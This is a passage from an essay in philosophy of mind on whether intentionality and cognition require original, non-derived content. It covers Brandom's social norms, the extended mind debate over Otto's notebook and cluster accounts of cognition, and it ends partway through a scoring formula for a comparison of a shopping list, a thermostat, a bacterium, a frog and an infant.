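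Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) puts reasons at the center of the practice. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red isn't claiming that anything is red, because it doesn't know what follows from that or what would count against it. When Marta tells a neighbor that the shop has milk, she takes on a commitment. She can't then say that the shop has nothing in stock, and the neighbor may ask how she knows. If she replies that she was there this morning, she has given a reason, and the neighbor can repeat the claim on her authority. Each speaker keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say, as players keep score in a game. For Brandom, the content of a claim is its role in this game of giving and asking for reasons.

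The social view is attractive because a solitary creature's behavior fits many different rules, as Marta's sums fit both plus and quus. With nobody to correct it, there may be no difference between its following a rule and merely seeming to. But a community's corrections so far are also finite, so they too fit both plus and quus. Brandom accepts this, and holds that corrections can themselves be correct or incorrect and that norms can't be reduced to facts about who punishes whom. This avoids the problem, but it makes the account less useful to anyone who hoped social behavior would explain where norms come from.

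A whole community can also be wrong, since everyone might agree that whales are fish. Haugeland came to think that conformism could not explain this. Kiverstein and Rietveld report that he distinguished proper performance, which is doing what the community does, from getting things right. Brandom answers that majority agreement does not settle what is correct, because any speaker can distinguish what another person takes to follow from a claim from what really follows. The neighbor can say of the animal in the dark field that Marta believes it to be a horse, and add that it is a cow. Kiverstein and Rietveld point out that practices include the things people deal with as well as the people. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier posited a planet between Mercury and the sun, and he was wrong because the solar system contains no such planet.

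### Animals, infants and the first norms

If all original intentionality is social, then a rat that lives alone has none, and neither does a newborn baby. We could still speak of what the rat wants, but its wants would depend on our practice of interpreting it. Haugeland accepted something like this, calling the intentionality of animals and robots "ersatz" and comparing it to the purpose of a heart. A heart is supposed to pump blood, but it has no purposes of its own and doesn't hold itself to any standard.

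This comparison is unfair to animals. A rabbit whose path is blocked looks for another way to its hole, whereas a heart with a blocked valve does not look for another way to get the blood through. Haugeland was correct that people can ask whether their standards are right, and the rabbit does not ask this. But that doesn't show that only a creature that can question its standards has any. Kiverstein and Rietveld conclude that he set the requirement too high.

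Coelho Mollo adds evidence from developmental psychology. According to the theory of core cognition, humans are born with ways of representing objects, numbers and agents, which some other animals also have. If this is right, these representations can't get their content from social practice, because children have them before they join any practice. Korbak (2019) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing against Hutto and Myin that learning without a teacher can produce states with content.

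Brandom's later work leaves more room for animal intentionality. In a 2011 passage that Steiner quotes, Brandom treats the practical intentionality of animals as a basic kind, and suggests that conceptual thinking could be seen as a special form that developed from it. The objection about infants and rats then applies only to his account of *conceptual* content. A defender could reply, probably correctly, that rats don't have concepts in his demanding sense.

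A more serious objection is that creatures seem to need minds before they can have norms. To scold someone for burning a digging stick, you have to notice what she is doing with the stick and treat it as different from what others do. To imitate someone, you have to pick out what to imitate. If all intentionality comes from social practices, nobody could have had the abilities needed to start one. Heras-Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, treats this circularity as the central difficulty for the social view.

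Hutto and Satne propose to break the circle with ur-intentionality. Evolution prepares animals to respond to certain things, and social animals can also train one another to respond to new ones. The creature that scolds needs to be directed at the burning stick, but it doesn't need a thought with content about the stick. This seems to me the best reply, but anyone who thinks that *all* original intentionality is social can't use it. The scolder was directed at something before the practice existed, so its directedness didn't come from the practice.

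### Two levels

Carl Sachs accepts both practical directedness and the social account, each for a different kind of intentionality. In *Intentionality and the Myths of the Given* (2014), he distinguishes the *somatic* intentionality of a living body finding its way around from the *discursive* intentionality of people who make claims and answer for them. People have both kinds, and he regards each as original rather than as a lesser version of the other.

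Claims and bodily engagement also have different standards. A claim is meant to describe how things are, regardless of who makes it and where that person is standing, while a body needs only a good enough hold on its situation. Commenting on Hutto and Myin's proposal, Sachs suggested that neuroscientists could keep speaking of representations at the bodily level, as long as they distinguished these from the representations involved in making claims. He borrowed two labels for this from the philosopher Huw Price. An *e-representation* tracks something in the environment, and an *i-representation* has a role in inference.

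Sachs's proposal handles the songbird better than Hutto and Myin's account does. The bird's memory keeps track of a song and can be inaccurate, so we can call it a representation without claiming that the bird has asserted anything. But the proposal raises the question of why both levels should be called "intentionality". Steiner answers that both have a target, and that some things with a target also have content. Whether we should expect a single kind of intentionality at all is a larger question. We also still need to explain how creatures that had only the bodily kind came to have the other.

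### From catching a ball to making a claim

Hutto and Myin's account of the transition has two stages. Creatures first learn from one another by attending to what others attend to. Some later develop public symbols and, with them, the practice of claiming that things are so. As Thompson complains, this account names the stages without explaining how one leads to the next. Moyal-Sharrock, in *From Deed to Word*, thinks there is less to explain than Hutto and Myin suppose, because speaking is an extension of acting and not something different in kind. That may be so, but an extension also needs explaining. Even if writing does not differ in kind from other things people do with their hands, it is still reasonable to ask how it began.

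Some recent work tries to fill the gap with ecological psychology, the approach to perception that James and Eleanor Gibson founded. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* first asks how an individual comes to have targets. It argues that an inherited mechanism is not enough, since a child can be born with all the brain areas needed for speech and never speak if nobody talks to her. The animal also has to learn which features of its surroundings to rely on.

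Catching a ball is a good example. A beginner may go by the ball's shadow or the noise it makes. Experts rely on how the ball's image grows as it approaches. Let *θ* be the angle that the ball takes up in the catcher's view. The useful quantity, called *tau*, is this angle divided by the rate at which it is growing:

*τ* = *θ* / (d*θ*/d*t*)

If a ball of width *w* is at distance *d* and approaches at a steady speed *v*, then the angle *θ* it takes up in the catcher's view is about *w*/*d*, and *θ* grows at a rate of about *wv*/*d*². Dividing *θ* by its rate of growth gives *d*/*v*, the time until the ball arrives. So if the ball takes up 2 degrees of the catcher's view and is growing by 4 degrees a second, she has about half a second left, and she doesn't need to know the ball's size, distance or speed. Studies of people balancing poles and punching falling balls have found the same kind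 of progress from less reliable to more reliable information. The researchers conclude that learning to perceive is learning to establish a target.

This explains how a person gets better at reaching a target, but not how she came to have one. The beginner who goes by the shadow is already trying to catch the ball, and she counts as improving only because catching it is her goal. The paper's account of learning likewise begins with an organism that has a goal to satisfy. Inherited needs could supply the earliest goals, and learning could then refine them and add others. That combination is plausible, but the directedness would then be original mainly because of the inherited needs.

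Heras-Escribano (2025) argues that Hutto and Myin assume the later step, from directedness to content, instead of explaining it, and proposes combining ecological psychology with a non-descriptive view of social norms. On this view, calling something correct evaluates it rather than describing a further fact about it. We therefore don't have to find correctness among the facts about brains or behavior, just as we don't have to find the rule against moving a rook diagonally in the wood the rook is made of.

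Suppose a two-year-old points at a cow and says "dog", and her father says "No, cow." Ecological psychology can explain how she learns to attend to the features that matter, and the social-norms view explains why her father's remark is a correction rather than just another noise. But she might only be learning which sounds please her father. She is making a claim when she treats the animal itself as the standard for whether she is right, for instance when she looks again, decides that it really is a dog and tells her father so. This is Haugeland's distinction between proper performance and getting things right. Neither better attention nor her father's evaluation of what she says explains why she would disagree with him on the basis of what she sees.

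The proposal explains this child's case better than that of the first speakers. She can pick up the habit of making claims, arguing about them and checking them by looking from the people she grows up among. The first people to make claims had nobody to learn it from, and in their case the combination of skilled perception and social correction still assumes the step it was supposed to explain.

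## Must a cognitive process have non-derived content?

Marta writes a shopping list so that she won't have to remember what to buy. Most people would say that the list merely helps her memory, but some philosophers think that writing on paper can be part of a person's memory. One of the main objections to their view is that writing has only derived content.

The objection appeals to a *mark of the cognitive*, a feature that makes a process cognitive. Perceiving, learning, remembering and reasoning are standard examples of cognitive processes. The mark of the cognitive is narrower than Brentano's mark of the mental, since a toothache is mental but hardly seems cognitive.

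### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the museum, finds that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have believed that instead, even with exactly the same brain. (A footnote explains that the article lists its authors in order of how strongly they believe its thesis.)

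Clark and Chalmers's argument relies on what Clark later called the parity principle. Under this principle, a process outside the head is part of someone's thinking if we would readily count it as such were it inside the head. They introduce the principle with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and using the rotation button takes about 300. Players therefore often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, and not just to put it in place. If a chip in a player's brain turned the shapes, we would probably call this thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no important difference between the chip and the button.

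Under the principle, not every note counts as a belief. Otto rarely acts without checking his notebook when it is relevant, he can easily find what he needs in it, and he trusts what he finds. Marta's list probably doesn't meet these conditions, because she uses it once and throws it away.

A natural reply is that until Otto reads the address, he believes only that it is in his notebook, not that the museum is on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers answer that this adds "one step too many", since we don't say that Inga at first believes only that the address is in her memory. Their answer works if Otto uses his notebook as unthinkingly as Inga uses her memory, but someone who has to hunt for the right page presumably does have beliefs about the notebook.

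### Adams and Aizawa's objection

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who also defended original intentionality against Dennett, agree that being inside the skull can't be what makes a process cognitive. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they accept that cognition *could* extend beyond the body, as digestion does in some spiders, which inject enzymes into their prey and suck out the result. They deny only that ordinary human tool use extends cognition in this way.

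*Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition* adds that the mere possibility of extended cognition isn't radical, since it follows from the familiar view that minds could be made of many different materials. But Clark and Chalmers claimed more than that possibility, because Otto needs only a pen and paper.

Adams and Aizawa propose two conditions that every cognitive process must meet:

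- *The content condition:* it involves non-derived content.
- *The causal condition:* it works in one of the ways that are distinctive of cognition, which science has to discover.

Adams and Aizawa argue that Otto's notes lack non-derived content. The words in the notebook mean what they do by convention, whereas no convention makes a state of Inga's brain about the museum. So they conclude that the notes are not beliefs or memories. In Tetris, they argue, the shapes don't even have derived content, because the shapes are the blocks that the player has to fit together, not representations of them.

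Neil Levy describes the argument as an attack on vehicle externalism, the view that the things that carry our mental contents can lie outside our bodies. One could reject that view and still hold that what Jones thinks about depends on whether he grew up among horses or schmorses.

Adams and Aizawa's content condition doesn't require every part of a cognitive process to have non-derived content, and they admit that it is "unclear to what extent" each state must involve it. In their example, a thought consists of symbols in the brain, some of which might work like parentheses, which have no content of their own but help to organize symbols that do. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, took this to concede the whole issue, since Otto's notes might also be parts of a cognitive process that lack non-derived content. Adams and Aizawa replied in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010) that they had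 meant to exclude any process that involves *no* non-derived content.

This condition doesn't yet exclude the notebook. Otto reads the entry, understands it and sets off, and his perceptions and thoughts along the way have plenty of non-derived content. If all of that is one process, the process meets the condition. The notebook doesn't meet it while in his pocket, but the parentheses wouldn't either on their own. Clark makes a similar point about consciousness in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, his reply in the same volume. Even if every thinker had to be conscious, he argues, it would be crazy to require every part of a thinker to be conscious. To apply the content condition, we first have to decide whether the process stops at Otto's eyes or includes the page, which is what the two sides disagree about.

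Adams and Aizawa suggest that the parentheses would belong to a thought because of how they interact with symbols that have content. But Otto's notes also interact with his thoughts, so Adams and Aizawa need the causal condition to explain why only one kind of interaction counts.

Adams and Aizawa have some evidence here. Psychologists have found many regularities in how people remember. For example, people tend to remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle. Adams and Aizawa doubt that any interesting regularities cover people using notebooks, photo albums and strings around their fingers. They compare "memory" in this broad sense to Francis Bacon's list of hot things. No single science explains everything on that list, which included sunlight, horse dung and strong vinegar (because it burns the skin).

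Clark answers that processes inside the head may be just as varied. Conscious seeing, for instance, may work very differently from the unconscious use of vision to guide the hand. Adams and Aizawa seem to be right about the psychology of memory, since ignoring the differences between Inga and Otto would lead to bad predictions. But these differences may not matter to what someone believes. If Inga remembered the middle of a list as well as the ends, we wouldn't conclude that she had no beliefs about the museum.

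### Imagined circles and stored pages

Clark also argues that a cognitive process can mix derived and non-derived content. Suppose someone solves a problem by imagining the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram, where the overlap stands for whatever belongs to both groups. The overlap has this meaning by convention, but imagining the circles is surely part of the person's thinking.

According to Adams and Aizawa, Clark has confused a drawing with a mental image. Convention gives the drawn circles their meaning, but it doesn't follow that it gives the image its meaning. Perhaps nobody would have such images without the convention. But nobody would have had mental images of cars either if there had never been cars, and a thought about a car doesn't get its content by convention. They add that a community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender because everyone can pick out the flag,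 but we can't pick out a pattern of neurons and agree on what it will mean.

The comparison with cars is good, but the point about neurons is weaker. We can decide that an imagined overlap will stand for people who own both a cat and a dog without knowing anything about our neurons, so that part of the image's meaning does seem to come from a decision. But nobody had to decide that the image is an image of circles, so it has some non-derived content, which is all that Adams and Aizawa require.

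Clark's other example is harder to answer. He imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of pages they have seen. When a Martian needs an address, it calls up the picture of a page and reads it. Clark thinks we would count the stored picture as part of the Martian's memory even before the Martian reads it. But the words in the picture have only conventional meaning, like those in Otto's notes. So if the stored picture is part of the Martian's mind, excluding Otto's notes would be mere prejudice.

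Adams and Aizawa discuss the circles at length in their 2010 chapter but, as Clark points out, they don't answer the Martian example. They could say that the stored picture represents what a page looked like, and that an extra smudge would make it misrepresent the page. The Martian would then remember the page without yet believing what it says. Otto's page isn't a memory of a page, for the same reason that the Tetris shapes don't represent blocks.

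This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a Martian who stored everything in this way would have few beliefs about streets or museums except while reading. A condition strict enough to exclude Otto's notebook might also exclude Inga's memory. On Searle's view, a dreamless sleeper's beliefs get their content from the conscious thoughts they could produce. If he is right, Inga's belief has only derived content until she thinks about the museum.

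### Does "derived" just mean "conventional"?

In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), Adams and Aizawa defined non-derived representations as those whose meaning does not depend on other representations or intentional capacities. Justin Fisher objected that long-term memories get their contents from perception. Inga presumably once read or heard where the museum was, so by this definition her memory would be derived.

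Aizawa (2010), in *The Boundaries Still Stand*, answers that "derived" here means "conventional", and that one part of the brain doesn't set up conventions for another. He draws a comparison with a machine that adds a stroke to a row of four strokes, which we have agreed stand for four. We might say that the machine has derived a sign for five, but it has only calculated with signs whose meanings come from us, and Aizawa doesn't mean "derived" in that sense.

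The narrower definition doesn't exclude Inga's memory, but it also fails to exclude some things whose content is derived. The message of Grice's drawing of Mr. Y and Mrs. X was derived, but it didn't depend on a convention. Suppose Otto can't write, so he draws the museum between a bakery and a church in his own style. No convention determines what such drawings mean, but Adams and Aizawa would hardly want to count his sketchbook as part of his memory.

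Those who think cognition requires non-derived content might do better to require that a representation not depend on anyone's interpreting it. Unlike Inga's brain, Otto's sketches need a reader. But the Martian's stored page needs one too, so this requirement excludes the sketchbook only if we also accept that the Martian doesn't yet believe what is on the page.

An agreed theory of non-derived content might settle some of these cases. Adams and Aizawa mention several theories, including those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan, but don't endorse any of them. Fisher complains that they never check whether Otto's notebook would qualify. Aizawa replies that a notebook could have non-derived content in principle, but that if a theory gave such content to *ordinary* notebook entries, that would nearly be enough to refute the theory. Testing a theory against clear cases is fair, just as we would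 reject a definition of "fish" that left out salmon. But if we choose a theory partly because it gives notebooks no content of their own, we can't use it as independent evidence about Otto.

Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, calls the lack of a theory "a glaring hole" in their position. His own view, cognitive integration, locates intentionality in what people do with external symbols. When Marta multiplies 347 by 957 on paper, she writes one number under the other, works out each column and notes what to carry. Menary counts this manipulation of symbols as part of her thinking. It is directed at finding the answer, so we don't have to ask whether the numerals have content apart from her use of them.

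Adams and Aizawa would accuse Menary of mistaking something that interacts with a thinker for part of the thinker. They joke that, on Clark's view, the pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is "coupled to the mathematician". Clark replies that no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either. This answers the joke but leaves open when a tool becomes part of a thinker. Menary can say that Marta's writing is a step in the calculation, since without paper she would have to do something else in its place. But he also has to explain why her activity is about numbers, and Adams and Aizawa will say that this depends on the non-derived content of her thoughts.

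### Do we need a mark of the cognitive?

O'Regan thinks this debate has stalled because both sides accept that mental states need non-derived content. O'Regan recommends that defenders of the extended mind drop this requirement and look for a different mark of the mental.

Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014), in *Extensive enactivism*, give up the requirement that cognition involve content, but they argue that doing so weakens Clark's position as well as Adams and Aizawa's. Clark relies on functionalism, the view that something is a memory because of the job it does, not what it is made of. They object that functionalism alone doesn't determine which jobs are cognitive. We naturally describe the notebook's job as storing the museum's address, but that description relies on content. Without content, we have only a chain of causes from ink through Otto's eyes and brain to his legs. Adams and Aizawa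 are no better off, because their causal condition then amounts only to the claim that cognition consists of certain causal processes. Finding the relevant mechanisms in the brain wouldn't show that cognition happens there, just as finding the engine inside a car doesn't show that driving happens inside the car.

Hutto and colleagues are right that functionalists have to say which jobs count as cognitive. They are less convincing when they conclude that basic cognition is "extensive", meaning that it involves an animal's surroundings from the start rather than beginning in the head and then spreading. Digestion has no content, but biologists can still say where it happens because they have a good theory of it. There is no comparable theory of cognition without content, so its boundary is unsettled, but that is no reason to put the boundary outside the skin.

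They also have some positive evidence. Experiments have shown that animals explore an object differently depending on whether they can climb it. We therefore have to mention the object to explain the exploration, just as we have to mention the prey to explain a hunt. Whether the object is part of the animal's cognition depends on whether "cognition" means the whole activity or only what the animal contributes to it.

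In *The socially extended mind* (2013), Gallagher thinks that the search for a mark is a mistake. On his view, participants in the debate assume that the mind consists of states with contents and then ask where those states are. Even when they apply the parity principle, they judge what happens outside the head by what they would accept inside it. He prefers to think of cognition as something people do, such as solving problems and making judgments, often with the help of institutions. A judge can't reach a legal verdict without laws and rules of evidence, so Gallagher counts these as part of the thinking. He treats hunger as only a cause of verdicts, even though in one study the share of favorable rulings fell from about 65 percent to almost zero between meals and rose again after the judges ate.

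Gallagher counts something as part of a cognitive process if the thinking couldn't be what it is without it. This seems too generous. A woman can't be a widow unless her spouse has died, but the death is not a part of her. Gallagher also says that when a farmer builds a fence to keep cattle in, handling the posts and wire isn't part of the cognitive process, but drawing on the local custom of building fences is. That may be right, but to say so he needs some view of what makes an activity cognitive, which is the question he rejects.

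He is more convincing when he says that requiring non-derived content favors one side from the start. Agreeing on a theory of content would not change this. Suppose everyone accepted Millikan's. Inga's memory would then have non-derived content, because its function comes from evolution and learning, while Otto's note would have derived content, because its function comes from his intention to remind himself. Clark could accept this, since he already finds it compelling that something about the notebook is conventional. But he would still disagree with Adams and Aizawa about whether something with only derived content can be part of a person's mind.

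## Is there a single mark of original intentionality, or a cluster of criteria?

Brentano looked for one feature that all mental phenomena share, and Adams and Aizawa looked for one that all cognitive processes share. But minds may be like games, which are hard to define by a single feature. Chess has a winner, solitaire has no opponent, and a child can bounce a ball against a wall without keeping score. A system might likewise have original intentionality because it has enough of the features on some list, even if no single feature is required.

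### Three questions

Someone who asks for a mark may want to know any of three things:

- What makes a state or process mental?
- What makes a system's intentionality original?
- What evidence tells us that a system has original intentionality?

What makes intentionality original may not be what makes something mental. The cells that fire when a toad sees a worm, for example, may have original content without being part of a mind. What a thing consists in can also differ from the evidence for it. Measles is an infection with a particular virus, but doctors long diagnosed it from a cluster of symptoms, including a fever, a cough, red eyes and a rash. Each symptom can have other causes, and some patients lack one or more of them. Original intentionality might also consist in a single property, even if we need many signs to detect it.

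A list of features is better evidence that a system's states are about something than that their aboutness is original. If a jay remembers where it hid its food, we have good reason to think its memory is about something. But engineers can build machines with memories, so we can't tell just from a system having a memory whether the memory's content came from somebody else.

### Why look for a single mark?

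A single mark would unify the subject and answer Rorty's complaint that pains and beliefs have nothing in common. It could also explain why certain features tend to occur together. Animals that learn flexibly usually also have needs, keep track of things that are out of sight and, as far as we can tell, feel pain. This would be a strange coincidence if the features were unrelated.

Third, a mark would prevent arbitrary verdicts about what counts as cognitive. Even Hutto and colleagues, who hold that some cognition lacks content, accept that anyone who rejects content as the mark needs a replacement, or there will be no clear way to tell what is cognitive from what is not. These verdicts can also affect research funding. Akagi (2017) points out in *Rethinking the problem of cognition* that public agencies shouldn't pay for research on plant cognition if plants have no cognitive processes.

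Only one of these reasons, that the features occur together, is evidence that a mark exists. It supports only the claim that the features have some common explanation, which might not be a property that all minds and only minds have.

### Incorrigible reports and functional roles

Rorty himself proposed a mark in 1970. Tortoreto (2024), in *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility*, explains that Rorty first distinguished mental *events*, such as thoughts and sensations, from mental *features*, such as beliefs, desires and moods. He held that our reports of mental events are incorrigible, meaning that no accepted procedure would make it rational to overrule them. If Marta sincerely says that she has a headache, nothing her doctor finds will count as showing that she doesn't.

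On Rorty's proposal, Marta is incorrigible about her headache, meaning that nobody has an accepted way to correct her, but she could still be wrong. The proposal therefore survives David Armstrong's objection to claims of infallible self-knowledge, that "if you can't be wrong, you can't be right either."

Rorty's mark, incorrigibility, is harder to apply to mental features such as beliefs and desires. If Marta says she wants to learn Greek but never opens the textbook, her friends may reasonably doubt her. Rorty replied that such reports are *nearly* incorrigible, because we seldom overrule them, and that this gives beliefs and desires a family resemblance to thoughts and sensations. So even his single mark needs a looser similarity to cover the whole mind.

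Rorty's mark also depends on what people currently accept. In *More On Incorrigibility*, he compared being mental to "being a capital crime", a status that an act can lose when the law changes. On this view, if people came to trust brain scanners over sincere reports, headaches would stop being mental, even though they would presumably hurt just as much.

Katalin Farkas proposed that a state is mental if its subject has privileged access to it, meaning the subject can know about it in a way nobody else can. Tortoreto raises two problems. You can feel the position of your own legs in a way no one else can, but their position isn't obviously mental. The Hogan twins, whose brains are joined, report feeling each other's sensations, and a sensation doesn't stop being mental because a second person can feel it. Tortoreto therefore prefers incorrigibility, since no one would have a procedure for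 correcting either twin's report.

Even if one of these proposals is right about what makes something mental, it can't explain original intentionality, because Marta's belief that she has a headache is already about something. The proposals are also little help with frogs, which don't report anything.

Functional role, the job a state does, is another candidate. Injuries cause pain, for example, and pain causes wincing and a desire for it to stop. This criterion has the advantage of applying to creatures that can't talk. But it faces the objection Hutto and colleagues raised against Clark, that we need to know which jobs count. If the answer is "those that involve representing things", we still need an account of intentionality.

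### Family resemblances and common causes

One of two ways to understand a cluster is as a *family resemblance*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for how games are related. He held that each game resembles some of the others, as cousins may share a nose or a chin, but no feature is common to all games. On this view, there need not be any explanation for why the features overlap as they do.

In what Richard Boyd calls a *homeostatic property cluster*, the properties occur together because some common cause keeps them together. Most metals, for example, are shiny, dense and solid at room temperature, and they conduct heat and electricity well. They have these properties because their outer electrons can flow freely through the metal. Mercury is a metal even though it is liquid at room temperature, and chemists can explain this exception with the same theory.

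We can infer more from one kind of cluster than from the other. If a new substance has several of the properties of metals, we can expect it to have the others, but if an activity is a game with two players, we can't infer that it has a winner. Boyd (1991) was answering a challenge from Ian Hacking, who had written that what puts things into a family "is not nature but people in concert". Boyd's appeal to a common cause is meant to show that nature does group them. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, warmly welcomed the theory and contrasted it with family resemblance.

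Other philosophers have since revised the theory. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that properties can form a stable cluster without a common mechanism, and that the stability is what matters. Muhammad Ali Khalidi agrees that a common mechanism isn't always present, but adds that the properties of a natural kind are causally structured rather than just a loose set.

### Buckner's eight kinds of flexibility

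Buckner, in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* (2015), applies Boyd's idea to cognition. Psychologists who study animals regularly have to decide whether an animal solved a problem by cognition or by something simpler, such as a reflex. Buckner collected the kinds of evidence they use and found eight forms of flexibility:

- *Sensitivity to context.* Vervet monkeys that hear an eagle alarm run out of the tree if they are in one, but take deeper cover if they are in the bushes.
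- *Speed.* Harry Harlow gave monkeys a long series of problems in which they had to choose between two objects. They eventually learned to use the first trial of each new problem to work out the answer.
- *Forming classes.* Pigeons that have seen many triangles respond to new triangles but not to figures that merely look somewhat like them.
- *Abstract learning.* Pigeons can learn whether all the icons in a display are the same, and then do this with icons they have never seen.
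- *Combining the senses.* If a horse sees one companion walk out of view and then hears a different horse's call from that direction, it looks for longer than if the call matches.
- *Inhibition.* An animal stops or reverses a learned response when the response no longer works.
- *Ordering.* An animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. It then chooses B over D, although each of them has brought a reward equally often.
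- *Expectation.* Rooks look longer at a picture of an object floating in the air than at one of an object resting on a platform.

An animal's behavior can be cognitive without meeting all eight criteria, but meeting one or two is not enough. Many animals learn very quickly to avoid a taste that made them sick. Buckner does not count this learning as cognition, because it works only for a narrow range of cues and the animal can't easily suppress the response.

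The eight forms of flexibility are a cluster in Boyd's sense only if they have a common cause. Buckner suggests two possible causes, which might be compatible. One is a set of brain structures, including the hippocampus, that specializes in learning how things are related. The other is a pattern of connections that many brain networks share. There is some evidence that the abilities go together, since tool use, imitation and the ability to reverse a learned response are correlated across many birds and mammals. But Buckner admits that the research is inconclusive, and the size of the hippocampus accounts for only 11.5 percent of the variation in cognitive ability. Octopuses and bees may remain borderline cases, as mercury is among metals.

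Buckner hopes that these forms of flexibility capture what people mean when they call "original" or "non-derived" representations central to cognition. This seems doubtful, because a navigator can use a chart very flexibly even though its content comes from the person who drew it. The eight tests do provide evidence that an animal uses information for its own purposes, which makes it less likely that its states depend on someone else to interpret them.

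### Rowlands's four conditions

Mark Rowlands's proposal in *The New Science of the Mind* (2010) also has several parts, but it isn't a cluster. He holds that a process is cognitive if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It processes information, by manipulating and transforming structures that carry it.
2. Its proper function is to make information available to the subject or to further processing.
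3. It does this by producing a representational state.
4. It belongs to the subject of that state.

Rowlands's four conditions are jointly sufficient for a process to be cognitive, but he does not claim that they are necessary, so a process that fails one of them might still be cognitive. On a cluster account, by contrast, a process can qualify without meeting every criterion.

Rowlands's fourth condition, ownership, is meant to prevent "cognitive bloat", according to Metapsychology's review of his book, *The New Science of the Mind*. Rowlands thinks that cognitive processes can extend beyond the body, and without this condition a person's mind might include every entry in a telephone directory. But it is hard to say what makes a process belong to someone. Rowlands says that the owner must be roughly an organism that can detect changes in its surroundings and modify its behavior accordingly,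 which bacteria can do. The third condition relies on the notion of a representational state, so it can't be used to explain what makes something a representation.

### Is "intentionality" the name of one thing?

All these proposals would have the wrong target if intentionality were several relations instead of one, as Beasley argues in *Pragmatism About Content Through Pluralism About Intentionality*. Processes inside an organism or machine can track things, whole organisms can pursue goals, and people can make claims with definite contents. Beasley counts all of these as intentionality and denies that any one kind is primary. Sachs's distinction between bodily and discursive intentionality was a step toward this view.

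Beasley's main argument concerns a parent who responds to a baby's cry. The response has a goal, since it succeeds only if it relieves the baby's distress. But the response alone does not settle whether the parent took the cry to mean *hunger* or *pain or hunger*. Beasley concludes that we can't build the contents of language out of activities that lack content. Claims have content from the start because they belong to practices with rules.

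A parent's later behavior may reveal more about how he interpreted a baby's cry than Beasley allows. If the parent tries a bottle first and checks for a stuck diaper pin only when the baby refuses it, he seems to have treated the cry as one of hunger. But Beasley is right that a single response can't make distinctions as fine as words can.

Pluralism can settle some disputes. Whether a hawk "has intentionality" may depend on whether we mean the ability to chase a squirrel or the ability to claim that there is one. But Beasley also wants to stop thinking in terms of original and derived intentionality, and pluralism gives us no reason to do that. Whichever kind of intentionality we mean, we can still ask where it came from. For example, a hawk and a homing missile both track their targets, but only the missile got its target from its makers.

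### Doing without a definition

Allen (2017), in *On (not) defining cognition*, thinks that scientists and philosophers should stop trying to define cognition. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, and this hasn't held them back. They study viruses with the same methods they use for cells, whether or not viruses are alive. Allen wants researchers to study particular abilities, such as memory and decision-making, wherever they turn up. He calls this attitude "relaxed pluralism".

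One of his examples is an experiment on *Salmonella* that Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland published in 1972. These bacteria alternate between tumbling at random and swimming steadily, and they can swim toward higher concentrations of a chemical that attracts them. A bacterium is too small to do this by comparing the concentrations at its two ends, so Macnab and Koshland proposed that it compares the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago. To test this, they suddenly raised the concentration everywhere at once, so that no direction was better than any other. The bacteria began to swim steadily, each in a direction that depended on how it had been moving just before.

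Macnab and Koshland put "memory" in quotation marks, but many biologists no longer do. Allen thinks these biologists are right, partly because the molecules involved are related to ones that brains use in learning. Asking whether this is *genuine* cognition would add nothing to the research.

He is not persuaded by Boyd's clusters either. Memory, learning and problem solving may have a common cause, but that would not by itself make them an important natural kind. Radios, fuel injection and adjustable mirrors also occur together in cars and run off the same electrical system, and nobody thinks they form one.

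Akagi agrees that research can go on without a definition, but thinks a good account of cognition would still be worth having. Such an account should describe where experts disagree instead of taking sides. If some experts say plants have cognitive processes and others deny it, the account should represent plants as a controversial case. Akagi calls this standard "ecumenical extensional adequacy".

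Allen makes a strong case about the word "cognition", which covers many different abilities, but it is less clear that his advice applies to original intentionality. We could know everything about how a bacterium's memory works and still wonder whether it is *about* the sugar. Allen would reply that the distinction between derived and non-derived content plays no part in the science. He may be right, but a shopping list depends on people for its meaning in a way that a shopper's thoughts do not, whether or not scientists need a term for that difference.

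### Scoring a bacterium and a baby

We can test the idea of a cluster by applying seven criteria to five cases, including a bacterium that swims toward sugar and a six-month-old infant.

| | Error by its own standard | Sensitivity to absent things | Content used by the system itself | Flexible learning | Needs of its own | Experience | Participation in norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping list | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
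| Thermostat | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Unclear | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Frog | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Infant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. If a chemist adds a substance that attracts the bacterium but can't feed it, the bacterium makes an error on Millikan's theory, but others would say it is only reacting to a trigger. The only absent thing the bacterium is sensitive to is the concentration a moment ago. The thermostat uses its own reading to control the heat, but it does so for the people in the room. The "No" under experience for the bacterium is a reasonable assumption that has not been established.

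To get a verdict, we have to decide how much each criterion matters. Suppose "Yes" counts as 1, "Partly" or "Unclear" as ½, and "No" as 0. Let *s*₁ to *s*₇ be a system's scores on the seven criteria and *w*₁ to *w*₇ the weights we give them, which add up to 1. The total is then:

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₇*s*₇

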